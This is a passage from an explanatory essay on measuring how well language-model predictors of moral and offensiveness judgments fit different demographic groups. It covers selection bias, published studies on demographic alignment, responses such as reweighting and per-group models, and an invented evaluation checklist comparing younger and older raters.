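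Choosing what to hold constant when reweighting also requires an assumption about causes. Pfohl and colleagues warn that reweighting can mislead when the predictor is poor. Perhaps group B's items are hard because they concern religious dress and the developers had few examples of such cases. The item mix would then explain the gap arithmetically, but better training data would still help group B. Its members will also still get 69% accuracy if they bring those cases to the finished system.

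*Selection bias* can defeat all of these checks. Imagine a study of insulting comments in which half of each group would call the comments wrong, but upset people often quit. In group A, half of those who would say "wrong" finish the study, and in group B only a quarter do. Of everyone else, 80% finish. (These completion rates come from one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations; the rest is invented.) Among those who finish, the share who say "wrong" is

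Group A: 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 38.5%

Group B: 0.50 × 0.25 ÷ (0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 23.8%.

A predictor built and tested on these answers will look accurate, even though it has learned a difference of nearly 15 points that doesn't exist. This happens because whether people quit depended on their judgment. If quitting had depended only on the group, or only on the item, the best predictor that used both would still be right about the people who left. Excluding raters because they disagree with the majority causes the same problem. Testers can at least record who quits, from which group and after which item.

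### What a gap is evidence of

Researchers disagree about what a gap means even when it remains after these checks. Some see it as evidence of whose perspective the developers built into the model. Others think demographic groups are poor proxies for differences between individuals.

The best evidence for the first view comes from Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They compared 23 open models, none among the strongest now available, with 971 people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They scored each model's spread of answers using OpinionQA's method. By default, the models fit White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. The smaller gap is about a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. All the models fit college-educated raters best, and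 men and women about equally well. Equalizing the number of raters did not change the order of the groups, at least for the instruction-trained models.

Eleven of the models were available in both base and instruction-trained versions. When the prompt described a Black rater, the base versions moved closer to Black raters' answers, while the instruction-trained versions moved away from them, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. Both versions of a model share the same original training, so the developers' later changes probably caused the difference.

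The gap may not reflect a difference in moral perspective, though. On offensiveness, Black raters' average was 0.052 above the general average on a scale from 0 to 1, and mentioning a Black rater raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the general average, but mentioning a woman raised the ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile shifts ratings in a direction with little connection to the group's real views, which helps only if the ratings needed to move that way. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2025) includes a useful control for this, a placebo prompt that gives the rater's house number, and reports notable effects of gender, race and age in the demographic prompts.

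The agreement between Occhipinti's study and the earlier five-dataset study is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both use POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, so many of the Black raters whom the models fit badly are the same people.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found recurring demographic misalignment in four small models from two families. They suspect that the cause is the text such models are trained on, which would explain why unrelated models share the pattern. However, they tested the models' answers, not the training text.

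The case for the second view starts with the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues gave every rater a separate output layer in their model, trained on that person's own ratings. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared these with layers shared by random groups of the same sizes. Predictions were no better with the real groups than with the random ones, and neither clearly beat the model without groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for large language models. Training them on raters' demographics didn't help significantly, but training them on individuals' own ratings did, by a relatively large margin.

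If a gap between women and men comes from their experiences and values, the label "women" in a table of results is only a rough proxy, because experiences and values vary greatly among women. Publishing the gap could encourage readers to assume that every woman holds the average woman's view.

This argument also has limits. The model in the first study had already seen many of each person's ratings, so a group label could add little. Developers rarely know that much about their users. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can still provide a starting estimate, and they expect more benefit when the texts are about those groups.

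The two views are largely compatible. A predictor can fit a group worse on average even when the group label is nearly useless for predicting any one member. To check whether differing values explain a demographic gap, a tester can compare members of both groups who gave similar answers to separate questions about values. If the gap disappears, values explain it. But in a hypothetical case where 70% of group B and 20% of group A hold the outlook that the predictor fits badly, group B still bears more of the errors. It has reason to complain even if group membership is only a proxy for that outlook.

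### Does every group deserve an equal fit?

Making a predictor fit two groups equally well worsens its average fit when it must give everyone the same answer. For the first section's panel of 90 group A raters and 10 group B raters, the best single estimate was 26%, which is 6 points from group A's 20% and 54 points from group B's 80%. Only an output of 50% is equally far from both groups, and it raises the average distance per rater from 10.8 points to 30.

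Some people would accept that trade-off. A company that says its system predicts "people's" judgments makes that claim to everyone who relies on it, so members of a small group have as much reason as anyone else to expect it to be true.

The strongest objection to requiring equal fit is that there are endlessly many groups, and some consist of people who share a contempt for others. It would be strange to make a hate-speech filter match the judgments of committed racists as closely as everyone else's. But a political scientist who studies racism needs accurate predictions of those judgments. The demand for equal fit is therefore much more convincing when predictions are used to describe people than when they determine what a system will do. When they determine what a system will do, someone has to justify the weight each group's judgments get. Pfohl and colleagues restrict their analysis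 to uses where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and they leave open when that is so.

### Responses and their costs

Recruiting more raters makes sense when a gap is too uncertain to act on, as the gaps for GPT-4 on DICES were. The new data may show that there was no gap. If the gap is real, more raters will only make the estimate of it more precise, unless the developer also uses their judgments to improve the predictor.

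A developer can instead give group B's existing judgments more weight when building the predictor. If the 10 people in group B count as much as the 90 in group A, the best single output becomes 50%, with the cost to group A described above. The result also becomes noisier. The number of equally weighted raters that would be as informative is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = (90 × 1 + 10 × 9)² ÷ (90 × 1² + 10 × 9²) = 36,

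so 100 raters now provide about as much information as 36.

Training a separate predictor for each group avoids the compromise that a single predictor makes between groups. But each predictor has less data to learn from, and using them requires knowing which group a user belongs to, even though everyone belongs to several. Still, in an experiment with census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that separate models corrected poor calibration for people in the racial category "Other", while a single model with race as an input did not. Extracting separate principles for each group is another version of this approach.

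Naming the group in the prompt takes much less work, but it made the instruction-trained models in Occhipinti's study fit Black raters worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) notes that such prompts sometimes help and sometimes hurt, and that researchers lack a principled explanation of why. A developer would have to test the prompt separately for every group it names.

Another option is to show several groups' verdicts, such as "62% of younger people and 35% of older people would call this wrong". This shows the disagreement and leaves the decision to the user, though the user may have wanted the system to decide. Each figure has to be tested separately against real judgments. Percentages are better than one verdict per group, which would suggest that all older people agree.

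A predictor can also abstain when it is uncertain. Lai and colleagues found that models were less certain about texts on which raters disagreed, so abstaining would remove some contested cases. But when the models chose a label that no rater had chosen, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones, so a rule based on confidence would miss many of those errors. Abstaining can also hide a gap. If the predictor in the first example answers only easy items, it scores 90% for both groups, but it answers 80% of group A's items and only 30% of group B's. A tester should therefore report the share of items answered for each group.

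Narrowing the claimed use takes the least work. A developer might state that a system predicts the judgments of American adults under 60 about workplace conduct, and that nobody should use it for anyone else. This doesn't make the predictions more accurate for any group, and it protects the excluded groups only if customers read and follow the restriction.

### A completed checklist

The table shows results from an invented evaluation. A company wants a language model to predict which workplace cases its employees will find unacceptable, and suspects the model fits older employees' judgments less well than younger employees'.

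| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claimed use | Choosing cases for an ethics course in one country |
| Predictor | One language model, with its version, the test date and the full prompt |
| Items | 200 yes-or-no cases, written after the model's training data end |
| Raters | 300 workers under 40 and 300 aged 60 or over, drawn at random from a national panel |
| Assignment | 40 random cases per rater, about 60 ratings per case from each age group |
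| Choice of groups | Age, chosen before the test because older employees had complained; no other groups tested |
| Excluded raters | 9 younger and 21 older people who failed attention checks; the gap is 8 points with them included |
| Raters who quit | 4% of younger and 5% of older people, with no case standing out |
| Default fit | Individual accuracy of 74% for younger and 67% for older people |
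| Ceiling | 80% and 78%, so the model achieves 80% and 61% of the possible improvement over chance |
| Gap | 7 points; 95% interval from 4 to 10, resampling raters and cases; p = 0.0002 from 5,000 shuffles of raters |
| Direction | The model calls 36% of cases unacceptable, younger people 38% and older people 46% |
| Steered fit | 74% and 66% when the prompt states the rater's age |
| Adjustments | None needed for item mix; 3 points between equally strict raters, reported separately because strictness may be part of older people's moral outlook |
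| Likely cause | The age groups judge the same cases differently, and the model is closer to younger people; the test can't show whether its training caused this |
| Response | Ask older employees directly instead of predicting their answers, and show both groups' ratings where their majorities differ |
| Not tested | People aged 40 to 59, other countries, and which group is right |
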